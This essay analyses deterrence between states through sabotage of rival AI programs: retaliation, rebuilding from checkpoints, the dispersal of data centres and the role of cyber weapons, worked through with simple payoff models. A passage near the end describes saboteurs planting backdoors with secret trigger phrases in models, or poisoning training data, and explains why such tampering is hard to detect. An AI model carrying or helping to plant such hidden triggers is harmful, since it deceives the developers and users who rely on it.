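They lower the value of a race between two states because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and the loss of control over AI. Racing while the other state holds back is worth less than its advocates think because the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and rivals can steal its model weights or sabotage it. Mutual restraint is worth more because deterrence and cooperation both reduce the risks, and cooperation also brings other benefits.

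Under the advocates' numbers, a state should race whatever its rival does, but under the revised numbers it should race only if it expects its rival to race. Taken literally, the revised numbers make holding back the better choice once a state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too. A threat of sabotage could help by making each government more confident that the other will not race.

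Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better defenses could undermine deterrence. A well-funded project may eventually use so many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws that even a powerful state's hackers cannot disable it. Better surveillance may defeat covert sabotage too. Missiles would then be the only threat left, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". A state might fire at a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced AI there, perhaps after the rival had begun to hide its work. Deterrence could become unstable even if only some rivals lost the ability to use cyberattacks and covert sabotage.

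Hendrycks expects something much milder. He told Frazier that missile strikes would be "pretty needless" because an attacker could disable the power plant that supplies the data center. That may be true of today's data centers, but graduated sabotage requires such options to keep working as targets become harder to reach.

Deterrence also requires each government to believe that the others regard frontier AI as dangerous or decisive enough to justify an attack, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a saying from the nuclear world that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. They add that a long standoff might encourage states to build AI systems for use against their adversaries, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. It would also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. They cannot say which effect would be larger, or whether deterrence or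 a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They recommend pursuing international cooperation with determination, and conclude that whether to pursue deterrence "remains uncertain at this point". If states tried both, deterrence could give them time to seek a safer arrangement through cooperation.

### What restrains the saboteur

The preemption argument does little to explain why a state would refrain from sabotage when nobody is racing. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, states disrupt a project whenever they see it as an imminent threat, and a state that is behind has an interest in seeing such a threat.

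Unprovoked sabotage would also weaken the threat against racing. In the earlier example, a state's ordinary program is worth 10 and a successful race is worth 40. If rivals have an 80% chance of disabling the program when the state races, racing is worth 8 on average, so the state prefers to hold back and keep its 10. But if there is a 30% chance that rivals will disable the program even when the state holds back, restraint is worth only 7, and the state does better to race. MAIM can therefore deter racing only if states believe that restraint will keep them reasonably safe.

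An American official who mistakenly believed that China was racing the United States to superintelligence could do the same damage by ordering the sabotage of a Chinese project in good faith, which might convince Beijing that it had to race. Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They take Washington's repeated loosening of export controls on advanced chips as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. They think the story of a race has spread mainly in the United States, with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry.

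Hendrycks and Khoja's stabilizing measures would reduce such mistakes. States could use talks to clarify which activities provoke sabotage, and inspections to show that they were not engaged in them. Neither measure would remove the temptation for a state that wanted to overtake its rival even though it knew the rival was not racing.

In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM says that threatening all-out retaliation against saboteurs would amount to "effective hardening", and considers it plausible but destabilizing. The commenter also sees no reason why sabotaging a rival's AI project would generally prevent the rival from sabotaging yours. The commenter meant this to show that AI projects are mutually vulnerable, but it also gives a would-be saboteur a reason for restraint, because its own data centers would still be exposed after the attack.

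## Sabotaging the attacker's AI program in return

A state that has lost its AI program to sabotage could respond by disabling the attacker's program. Governments probably already have some of the means for this reciprocal sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, even when little is at stake, so they need no special reason to prepare some against data centers.

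### What the attack leaves intact

A nuclear first strike targets the forces the victim would use to retaliate, so each missile it destroys weakens the retaliation. Sabotaging an AI project doesn't have this effect, because even if the attacker destroyed every AI chip in the country, the victim would still have all its hackers, agents and missiles.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), includes a formula for the nuclear case that helps to show the difference. A state considering a first strike has a probability *π* of destroying its rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate. It gains *V* if it succeeds, suffers damage *D* if it fails, and pays a cost *I* either way. Striking is worthwhile only if

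*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 20. The prize has to be worth more than 22 to justify an attack with a 50% chance of success, but only a little over 2 if the chance is 95%. A more effective first strike makes the attacker more likely both to win the prize and to prevent retaliation.

With sabotage these two effects come apart. Let *s* be the chance that the sabotage succeeds and *r* the chance that the victim's reply does. The attacker may now suffer the reply even after a complete success, so the condition becomes

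*V* > (*I* + *rD*) / *s*.

If *s* is 95% and *r* is one half, the prize has to be worth more than 11. *D* would be smaller than in a nuclear war, because losing an AI program is much less terrible than losing cities. But the attacker cannot lower *r* just by sabotaging the victim's AI more thoroughly, and this is the best argument for treating reciprocal sabotage as a kind of second strike.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* denies that the AGI race has any equivalent of a survivable second strike. It assumes that the first state to build AGI that does what its makers want will dominate its rivals in every domain, leaving them nothing to retaliate with. Even on that assumption, a victim could sabotage the attacker's project in return until that project was finished. The victim would have plenty of time if the attack came years before anyone was close to AGI, but might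 have none if the attacker was a few weeks from finishing.

### Attackers with little AI to lose

Reciprocal sabotage threatens only a state with a valuable AI program. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. That weakness also means Russia would lose little if the United States sabotaged its AI in return. If *D* falls from 20 to 2 in the example above, the smallest prize that justifies an attack falls from more than 11 to about 2, even though the victim is just as likely to retaliate successfully. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something other than Russian AI.

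For the threat of reciprocal sabotage to deter an attacker, the attacker must also want to keep its program. Delaney expects that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Such a government might be content to see both programs stopped, so the threat might not deter it. The threat would matter more to a government that hoped to overtake the United States while the Americans rebuilt, because losing its own program would defeat the purpose of the attack.

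Reciprocal sabotage should therefore deter a state that wants to win the race more than it deters one that wants to end it. This helps MAIM, which needs states to be willing to sabotage a racing rival, because retaliation has the least effect on states that would give up their own programs to stop one. Real governments will not fit neatly into these two groups, since one that mainly wanted to stop its rival might still want to keep its own program in case the rival recovered.

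### Keeping a way into the attacker's networks

The victim's hackers may survive an attack on its data centers but no longer be able to get into the attacker's. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that cyberattacks are almost the opposite of nuclear weapons in this respect. An enemy that knows all about a nuclear missile still cannot reliably stop it, so the Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. A cyberattack depends on deception and usually fails once the target understands how it works. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

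Access can also disappear without anyone revealing it. Ablon and Bogart's RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a private collection, covering 2002 to 2016, of tools for exploiting software flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

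Although flaws last almost seven years on average, an attack that needs several of them to work together may fail much sooner. Suppose a planned reply relies on four flaws, each with a three-in-four chance of lasting 18 months. If they fail independently, the whole plan has only a 32% chance of still working at the end of that time. With three separate plans of this kind, the chance that at least one works rises to 68%. A state could improve these odds by replacing flaws as they fail, provided it finds out that they have failed.

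A state that plans to retaliate by sabotaging the attacker's AI program may not find out if its means of doing so has been disabled. Gartzke and Lindsay worry that hackers could secretly disable a nuclear command system, leaving its owner to rely on a deterrent that no longer exists. Similarly, a state that found foreign code in its data centers could make it harmless without removing it, and the code's owner would discover this only when it tried to retaliate. Deterrence would already have failed, because the attacker knew it had nothing to fear from that code.

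A state that plans to attack can prepare for retaliation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages defenders have over hackers: they control the layout of their networks, can monitor activity on them, and can add resources where needed, while attacks take time. A state that strikes first can use all of these advantages beforehand, which its victim had no chance to do.

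#### Showing that the threat is real

A state that relies on secret access also has trouble convincing others that it has this access. War on the Rocks notes that a missile test makes a threat more credible, but a public demonstration of a cyberattack may weaken the threat by prompting the target to patch its systems. Writers for the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, propose that a state could deliberately reveal one tactic to its opponent. The opponent would block that tactic but might reasonably conclude that the state had others.

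Revealing a cyberweapon uses up part of a state's arsenal, so this approach suits states that can replace what they reveal. The article *A matter of time* concludes that the short useful life of cyberweapons benefits great powers. A reputation for skill may also help deter attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrent benefit from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks, even though the government had wanted to keep the information secret.

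*AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers the lack of a clear American posture on attacks against AI a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. That would let a government threaten a response without describing its methods. Its example responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which a government can announce in advance without making them useless.

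#### Waiting or striking early

*A matter of time* describes a disagreement among strategists about whether weapons that expire make their owners more likely to attack. Martin Libicki thinks a state will save such a weapon until the need is greatest, while Andrew Krepinevich thinks the state may use it before the advantage disappears. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev argue that the answer depends on the type of weapon and on whether the stakes remain constant.

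The stakes in a race to superintelligence would probably rise as the projects neared completion, which is a reason for a state to save its best access to a rival's program for late in the race. Near the end, however, the state might have to use that access or lose it for good, even if nobody had attacked it yet. A submarine captain who expects to remain hidden does not face this choice. Relying on such access to retaliate might therefore deter a deliberate attack but make it less safe to wait in a crisis.

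Some means of sabotage should stay usable longer than a software flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay mention hardware implants that a target might be unable to reach in time even if it knew about them. Delaney also lists physical attacks by hired local criminals, who might cut a data center's cables or power supply, or bomb it. Better network security would not stop them, though guards might. A state that wanted a dependable way to retaliate would presumably prepare several of these alongside its cyberattacks.

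### How much damage a reply would do

If a state that is three months behind sets the leader back by ten months, it moves seven months ahead. If the victim then sets the attacker back by two months, the attacker still leads by five. To restore its three-month lead, the victim has to set the attacker back by ten months as well, when the attacker is expecting retaliation.

The available tabletop exercises suggest that sabotage would rarely do so much damage. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis draws on two of them, which he calls *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, and observes that sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. The teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which he describes as a stable dynamic. He has not yet seen even missile strikes halt AI development in such a game, though he acknowledges that the sample is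 limited.

These exercises support the idea that both sides could sabotage each other, but they offer less support for the idea that the threat of sabotage would deter either side. The players treated sabotage as a routine setback in developing AI, and the prospect of more of it did not make them stop.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers a larger set of games, 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* run by three of its authors. In this exercise, teams play governments and AI companies. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed progress but did not stop it, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn.

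Cyber power was often decisive late in these games, mostly because the side with stronger hackers stole the other's AI secrets. A sabotaged state could also respond with theft, which would leave the attacker's program running but take away much of the lead that the attack had won. However, a state that had just lost its data centers would need somewhere to run the stolen model.

The games are not evidence of how long real sabotage would delay a project, since the rules and the dice decide that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the facilitators helped design the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The games are somewhat better evidence of how people behave when they think a rival is about to win. But a player who attacks on the last turn faces no consequences on later turns, and no player risks losing a real country.

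A similar problem appears in Philip Root's RAND model of the American and Chinese race. Adding repeated play to the model strengthened the incentives to compete, as did adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Repeated play often encourages cooperation instead, because a player who betrays the other can expect punishment in the next round. One possible explanation for the difference is that a state does not fear that punishment if it expects to win the race in the current round.

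A reply might also do harm without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive military work. Any victim of sabotage could make the same claim about its attacker's models with almost no effort. But the attacker might dismiss the claim as a bluff, and the victim could not prove it without revealing what to remove.

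### Hackers who rely on AI

A state's hackers might depend on the same AI that the attack disabled. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams can raise their cyber power by developing better AI. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research. A state might therefore still be able to retaliate strongly even if its AI program was not the best.

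Evidence from 2026 makes the dependence look more serious. In April, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. A military team that came to rely on a model like this would be weaker without it, though Anthropic's caution does not show how much the model would help such a team.

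If a state has prepared its reply in advance, its hackers already have working tools and may need little help from an AI model. But if the attacker has closed off their access, they have to improvise, perhaps within days, and a model that can quickly turn a flaw into a working attack would be very valuable. Losing the AI program would therefore hurt the reply most when the prepared attack has already failed.

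The hackers could still use AI. Running a model for a small team takes far fewer chips than training one, so a surviving copy of the weights might be enough. Without a copy, they could use a model that anyone can download, though these are generally weaker than the best ones that companies keep to themselves. If the downloaded model were six months behind, the hackers would lose about that much progress.

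The attacker would meanwhile still have its best models, and its defenders could use them to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Half a year of this work might determine whether the retaliation succeeded. A state could reduce this danger by giving its military hackers their own copy of its best model and enough chips to run it, at a site with no connection to its main data centers. The copy would have to be made before any tampering. This reserve would be closer to a protected missile force than anything in the main AI program, because its purpose would be to hurt the attacker.

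### When a third state is close behind

Even an effective exchange of sabotage may help neither side if a third state is in the race. Suppose state A needs another 12 months to reach superintelligence, B needs 15 and C needs 20, and a successful attack sets a project back by ten months. If A and B successfully sabotage each other, A will need 22 months and B will need 25, so C will get there first.

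| What happens | A finishes after | B finishes after | C finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| B disables A's project | 22 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| A disables B's project in return | 22 months | 25 months | 20 months |

B wins by five months unless A retaliates, in which case B comes last. If A and B were the only states in the race, retaliation would just put B back where it started, three months behind A. With C also in the race, A's threat is more frightening to B, because B could end up worse off than if it had never attacked.

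But A's reply also means that C will win instead of B. If C is an ally, A may be willing to accept this. If A fears C more than it fears B, it may leave B's project alone, and B may attack because it expects A to do so.

The result also depends on how long the attacks delay each program. With setbacks of four months, A would finish after 16 months and B after 19, so C would still finish last. C overtakes B only if B's setback is longer than five months, and overtakes A only if A's is longer than eight. The attacks that would deter B most are therefore also the most likely to let C finish first.

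A and B could try to prevent this by sabotaging C as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the slowdown on both sides as an advantage of mutual deterrence, but a state near the front benefits if it escapes that slowdown. Each state would then need access to the networks of every serious competitor and would have to keep renewing that access. C would also have a motive to attack A secretly and let B take the blame.

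## Rebuilding from backups and surviving chips

Unlike retaliation, reconstitution might bring back what the victim lost. It means restoring a disabled AI project from its surviving weights, chips, sites and staff. How long this takes depends on what the attack damaged. A developer that loses a model's files can resume training within a day if it has copies elsewhere, but one that loses a large data center may wait a year or more for another.

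### What fits on a hard drive

Model weights take up little storage space. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights occupies two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Storing the weights at lower precision shrinks the files further. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per weight.

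The weights are enough to run a model but not to resume its training from the same point. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and the software that does this, called the optimizer, keeps running averages for every weight to guide the next step. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes this extra information as essential to restarting successfully. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per weight for a full snapshot, or checkpoint: two for the working copy and 12 for a more precise copy and the optimizer's averages. A trillion weights would therefore take 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A 10-gigabit connection would carry that to another city in a little over three hours. Even the training text is manageable, since 30 trillion words at six bytes each would fill about ten such drives.

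Developers save checkpoints often because their hardware fails often. Han and colleagues report that 419 unexpected failures interrupted 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3, about one every three hours. After a failure, engineers reload the latest checkpoint and repeat whatever the chips had done since. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-weight model, saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, and each save took 30 seconds. They would therefore lose an average of 24 minutes of training per failure. For a run that uses 16,000 chips and saves every half hour, *Checkmate* (2025) puts the average loss at 4,096 chip-hours, or about a quarter of an hour for the whole cluster.

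Unlike a breakdown, a missile strike may destroy the newest checkpoints along with the chips. Han and colleagues' system keeps its most frequent copies in a machine's own memory and in a neighboring machine in the same rack, and sends full copies to remote storage less often. This makes sense when single machines fail every few hours and whole racks hardly ever do. After an attack on the building, only the remote copy is left. A program that sent a full copy to remote storage once a day would lose at most a day's work. Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint every 48 minutes would take a steady 39 gigabits per second, which is a modest load for a large data center.

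### Chips, power and people

Chips and power lines cannot be restored from a backup. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates how long companies wait for a data center and its power equipment. The table adds chip installation times from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

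| What the victim has to replace | Typical wait in peacetime |
|---|---|
| A large data center, from approval to running chips | 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea, 42 in Germany |
| A large transformer in North America | More than two years on average, and up to five |
| A large gas turbine | Two to three years or more |
| On-site power of any kind in the United States | One to two years |
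| Chips that have already arrived | Three months in early 2025, a matter of weeks by the end of that year |

The slowest part to replace may be far from the most expensive. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost of a current data center, yet a site with all its chips intact is useless if it must wait two years for a transformer. Cooling is another weak point. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, note that some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, so an attacker could stop one by cutting off its water.

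The United States would probably replace chips faster than it restored power. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than any single data center in the world contains, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. (The H100 is a widely used AI chip that Epoch uses as a standard unit of computing power.) China has the opposite problem. It generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. An attack that destroyed chips would therefore hurt a Chinese program for longer, while an attack on transformers might do more damage to an American one.

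A government rebuilding after an attack could avoid peacetime waits by waiving permits, taking transformers meant for other customers and telling chipmakers whom to supply first. OpenAI opened the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months without such powers. But war can also slow construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how the 2026 war with Iran disrupted the Emirati ports that bring in building materials, and warn that it may become harder to attract power grid engineers, electrical engineers and construction managers.

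Researchers are harder to replace than builders, since much of what they know about making training work is not written down. Most of them would survive an attack on a data center, because they can work from an office in another city. To deprive a program of their know-how, a saboteur would have to attack the researchers themselves, which is much more provocative than cutting a cable.

### How compute is divided

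Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. China had 14% and the European Union less than 5%. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. The companies that train the best models often own very little. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

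These were the largest known sites in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's directory of data centers:

| Site | Power for computing equipment | Compute, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 |
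| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 |

China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

An attacker who wanted to disable American AI as a whole would have to hit many targets. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled that year. If the stock has kept growing at that pace, the five sites in the table hold just under a tenth of it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* attributes 44% of the world's AI compute to 86 sites.

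A single company's program is far more exposed. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about nine-tenths of its compute at two sites in Memphis, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Anthropic had around two-fifths of its compute at New Carlisle. If the best model in the country belongs to one company, a rival may be able to stop its work by hitting only a few buildings. Whether the country then keeps its lead depends on how quickly the company can move to someone else's chips.

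### Turning users' chips to training

Many of those chips are used to serve users. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve around a billion users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and, as Epoch AI infers from press reports, about $2.7 billion on serving customers. If either company lost half its compute, it could in principle continue its research at close to the old scale by cutting off its users.

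Companies already shift chips between training and serving users. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand to save money, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Companies also rent chips from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from the company now called SpaceXAI. More chips are outside the leading companies. Epoch thinks the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an emergency, a government could order rental deals that now take months to negotiate.

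Diverted chips are not quite as good as the ones they replace. Google's data centers run on its own chips, New Carlisle on Amazon's, and Microsoft's and Meta's mostly on Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt software written for one type to run on another. Chips that serve users also sit in many smaller clusters, whose connections may be too slow for a large training run.

Cutting off users deprives the company of income just when it has to rebuild, and hospitals, banks and perhaps the armed forces lose a service they depend on. A smaller first step would be to postpone experiments. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a company in its position could put them off and still finish the model it was training. This would set back its next model, because it finds improvements through those experiments.

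### Training across distant sites

Since no single surviving site may be big enough, the victim would probably want to spread one training run across several. Usually, each site has a copy of the model, trains on a different portion of the data, and averages its changes to the weights with those of the other sites after every step. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange involves about two terabytes.

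The speed of a training run split between two sites depends far more on how much data the link can carry than on distance, because light crosses 2,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about a hundredth of a second. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds of computing, after which the sites must exchange two terabytes of data. A link carrying 10 terabits per second can move that in 1.6 seconds, which hardly slows the run. A link carrying 100 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds, so the run takes nine times as long. If the sites exchange changes only once every 100 steps, waiting on the slower link adds just 8% to the computing time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the model may learn less from each step.

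Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread across distant sites. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which a site can make with slightly outdated weights.

By 2026 companies were routinely linking neighboring campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls training across several buildings and campuses a growing focus for the industry, and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. Evidence for training over much longer distances is weaker. China opened a network in December 2025 that connects 40 cities, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data center services, and the figure describes the network's efficiency, not how well a frontier model trained on it.

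A state that expects to train this way should lay the cables before it needs them and expect a rival to cut them.

### Ten sites, three destroyed

Take a state that runs its AI program at ten sites, and suppose that an attack destroys the three largest, which hold 50% of its compute. Before the attack, the program used half of its compute for research and training and half for serving users. It now stands still for a month while engineers restore checkpoints and move their work. Replacement sites open a year after the attack. If progress is proportional to the compute available for research and training, and the program runs at a fraction *f* of its old speed for the remaining 11 months, the setback in months is

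1 + 11(1 − *f*).

The result depends on where the program did its research and whether the state diverts chips from users. Suppose a diverted chip does 80% as much training as a chip it replaces.

| Where the program did its research | Users' chips diverted | Speed until rebuilt | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all ten sites | None | 50% | 6.5 months |
| Evenly across all ten sites | All | 90% | 2.1 months |
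| Only at the three largest sites | None | 0% | 12 months |
| Only at the three largest sites | All | 80% | 3.2 months |

A state with a six-month lead would keep it by diverting all its remaining chips from serving users to research, but would lose it if it diverted none. Diverting half might not be enough, because the setback would be 7.6 months if the program had done all its research at the lost sites.

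Diverting chips also matters more than rebuilding quickly. If rebuilding took two years instead of one, a program that had spread its research evenly would fall 12.5 months behind without diverted chips and 3.3 months behind with them.

These estimates are probably too high for a program that is still growing quickly. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. Suppose the state has 100 units of compute, plans to reach 400 within a year, and permanently loses 50. If its new sites still open on schedule, it ends the year with 350 units and needs only about another month and a half to finish the computing it had planned for that year. To cause a longer setback, the attacker would also have to hit the construction sites and the chip supply.

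The assumption that progress follows compute could be wrong in either direction. Researchers who have lost half their chips still have ideas, and may choose their experiments more carefully. But if only the largest site could train a particular model, the state might have to build another site that size before it could train that model.

### Backups that nobody trusts

All of this assumes that the checkpoints are sound. Missile damage is easy to identify, but a hacker or a disloyal employee might have tampered with the program for months before anyone noticed. Every checkpoint saved during that period could be corrupted.

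Engineers can detect later changes to a stored file by recording its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file does. The fingerprint doesn't help if the saboteur altered the model before anyone saved it, because the backup is then a copy of the sabotaged model.

David Abecassis argued in the essay for MIRI that developers watch performance closely enough to notice tampering and go back to an earlier version. That is plausible for sabotage that makes a model worse, but less so for a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until it receives a particular trigger, such as a phrase only the saboteur knows. A trigger of ten words from a vocabulary of just 1,000 could take 10³⁰ forms, so testers can't find it by trying them all. They would have to recognize signs of the backdoor inside the model or find out how the saboteur got in.

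Suppose they find that the break-in happened five months ago. The safe course is to go back to a checkpoint from before then, which throws away five months of training. That is more than twice the setback from losing half the compute in the best case above, even though every chip still works. If they can't date the break-in, they have to decide how far back to go. They may choose differently for a model that helps customers with their taxes than for one that plans military operations.

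Restoring an earlier checkpoint may not solve the problem. If the saboteur planted misleading documents in the training data, a clean checkpoint trained on the same data will pick up the same fault. The training software may also be compromised. If a company used a suspect model to write code or training examples for its successor, the successor is suspect too.

Some precautions would narrow the search. A program can keep old checkpoints on offline drives, store its data and code with dated fingerprints, and repeat short stretches of training to see whether the results match. A mismatch would not prove tampering, because large training runs rarely repeat exactly, and investigators would have to rule out harmless differences in rounding.

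Delaney suggests that China could merely claim to have planted malicious code in American models. Such a claim would work especially well just after an attack, when the victim needs its backups most and has the fewest people free to check them. Several weeks of checking would add to the setback even if the claim turned out to be false.

### Burial, dispersal and air defense

A state can also try to limit its initial losses, most drastically by building data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that underground construction would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, which would lengthen the usual American wait from 24 months to six to ten years. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the record would be about five times today's after two years, while an underground site begun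 now to match today's largest would still be mostly unbuilt.

They also put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars. Ordinary AI data centers cost about $29 billion per gigawatt according to Epoch AI (2025), so $300 billion would pay for around ten gigawatt-sized sites on the surface. Burial also doesn't protect everything. A site that draws a gigawatt of electricity has to get rid of a gigawatt of heat, and its power lines, transformers and cooling equipment have to reach the surface somewhere. An attacker who destroyed those would shut down the chips without damaging them.

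Dispersal is cheaper and works faster. If the state in the example had divided its compute equally among its ten sites, losing three would have removed 30% of it instead of 50%. The state could also build spare sites with power and cooling but no chips. Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of a site's cost, so an empty gigawatt site might cost around $6 billion. It could be running within weeks once chips arrived. Electricity would be hard to find because companies compete fiercely for grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a typical 100-megawatt site about $550 million. No company would leave a powered site empty for years unless a government paid it to.

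Spreading out the buildings gives little protection against hacking if they all run the same software, because one flaw may let hackers into every site. It also requires more cables, more guards and more employees whom a rival could recruit.

Air defense has the same problem that Wohlstetter found with bomber bases, because the defender has to protect every site while the attacker can concentrate on one. If an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile and the defenders fire two at each, each missile has a 4% chance of getting through. With ten missiles, the chance that at least one hits the data center is about one in three, and with 30 it is about 70%. The state needs 60 interceptors at each of its ten sites, or 600 in all, to fire two at each of 30 missiles wherever they arrive. It would also have to defend the power plants that serve the sites.

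Distance protects data centers in the largest countries. Vogt and Kollars point out that most American and Chinese sites lie within national borders, out of reach of all but the most aggressive attacks. Smaller or more exposed countries lack this protection. In 2026 Iranian missiles and drones hit three Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that rate, insuring a $29 billion site would cost about $1.45 billion, if any insurer would take it on. The payout would cover new chips but would not shorten the wait for a transformer.

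### What rebuilding takes from the attacker

Rebuilding changes only one term in the earlier condition for a worthwhile attack,

*V* > (*I* + *rD*) / *s*.

Rebuilding reduces the attacker's gain, *V*, but does not change the chance that the victim's reply succeeds, *r*, or the damage that the reply does, *D*.

Suppose each month of setback is worth 1 unit to the attacker, who loses 1 unit by attacking and succeeds 95% of the time. Without retaliation, the attack is worthwhile if it delays the victim by more than about a month. A victim that diverts chips to cut its setback from 12 months to 3.2 removes almost three-quarters of the attacker's gain, but the attack is still well worthwhile. If the victim also has a 50% chance of retaliating and inflicting 20 units of damage, the setback must exceed 11.6 months to justify the attack. A 12-month setback would barely meet that threshold, and a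 3.2-month setback would fall far short. Rebuilding therefore works well alongside retaliation, but it deters by itself only if the victim recovers almost at once.

Rebuilding also helps a state least when it is close to finishing. If the leader needs two more months and its rival needs three, even the shortest setback in the example, 2.1 months, lets the rival win, although the leader will be back at full strength within a year.

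Even if an AI program recovers completely from sabotage, its recovery does not harm the state that attacked it. That state loses what it spent on the attack and perhaps the ability to exploit a few software flaws, but it can try again if it has other ways into the program's systems.

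## Retaliating outside AI: trade, conventional force and nuclear weapons

A state that has lost its data centers still has its navy, its missiles and its control over exports, and it can threaten to retaliate with any of them. Strategists call this cross-domain deterrence. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) defines it as using threats of one type to discourage behavior of another type. For example, a government might threaten to answer a cyberattack with sanctions or an air strike.

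### Why a state would answer somewhere else

States moved contests to where they expected to do better long before anyone named the practice. In Lindsay and Gartzke's examples, Sparta tried to deter Athens with its army, while Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy. In 1940 Germany could not get an invasion force past the Royal Navy, so it first tried to defeat the Royal Air Force and later turned to submarines. In *Politics by many other means*, Lindsay and Gartzke (2020) compare choosing where to compete to choosing weapons for a duel. A good fencer will want swords, but a poor one may prefer pistols even though they make a death more likely.

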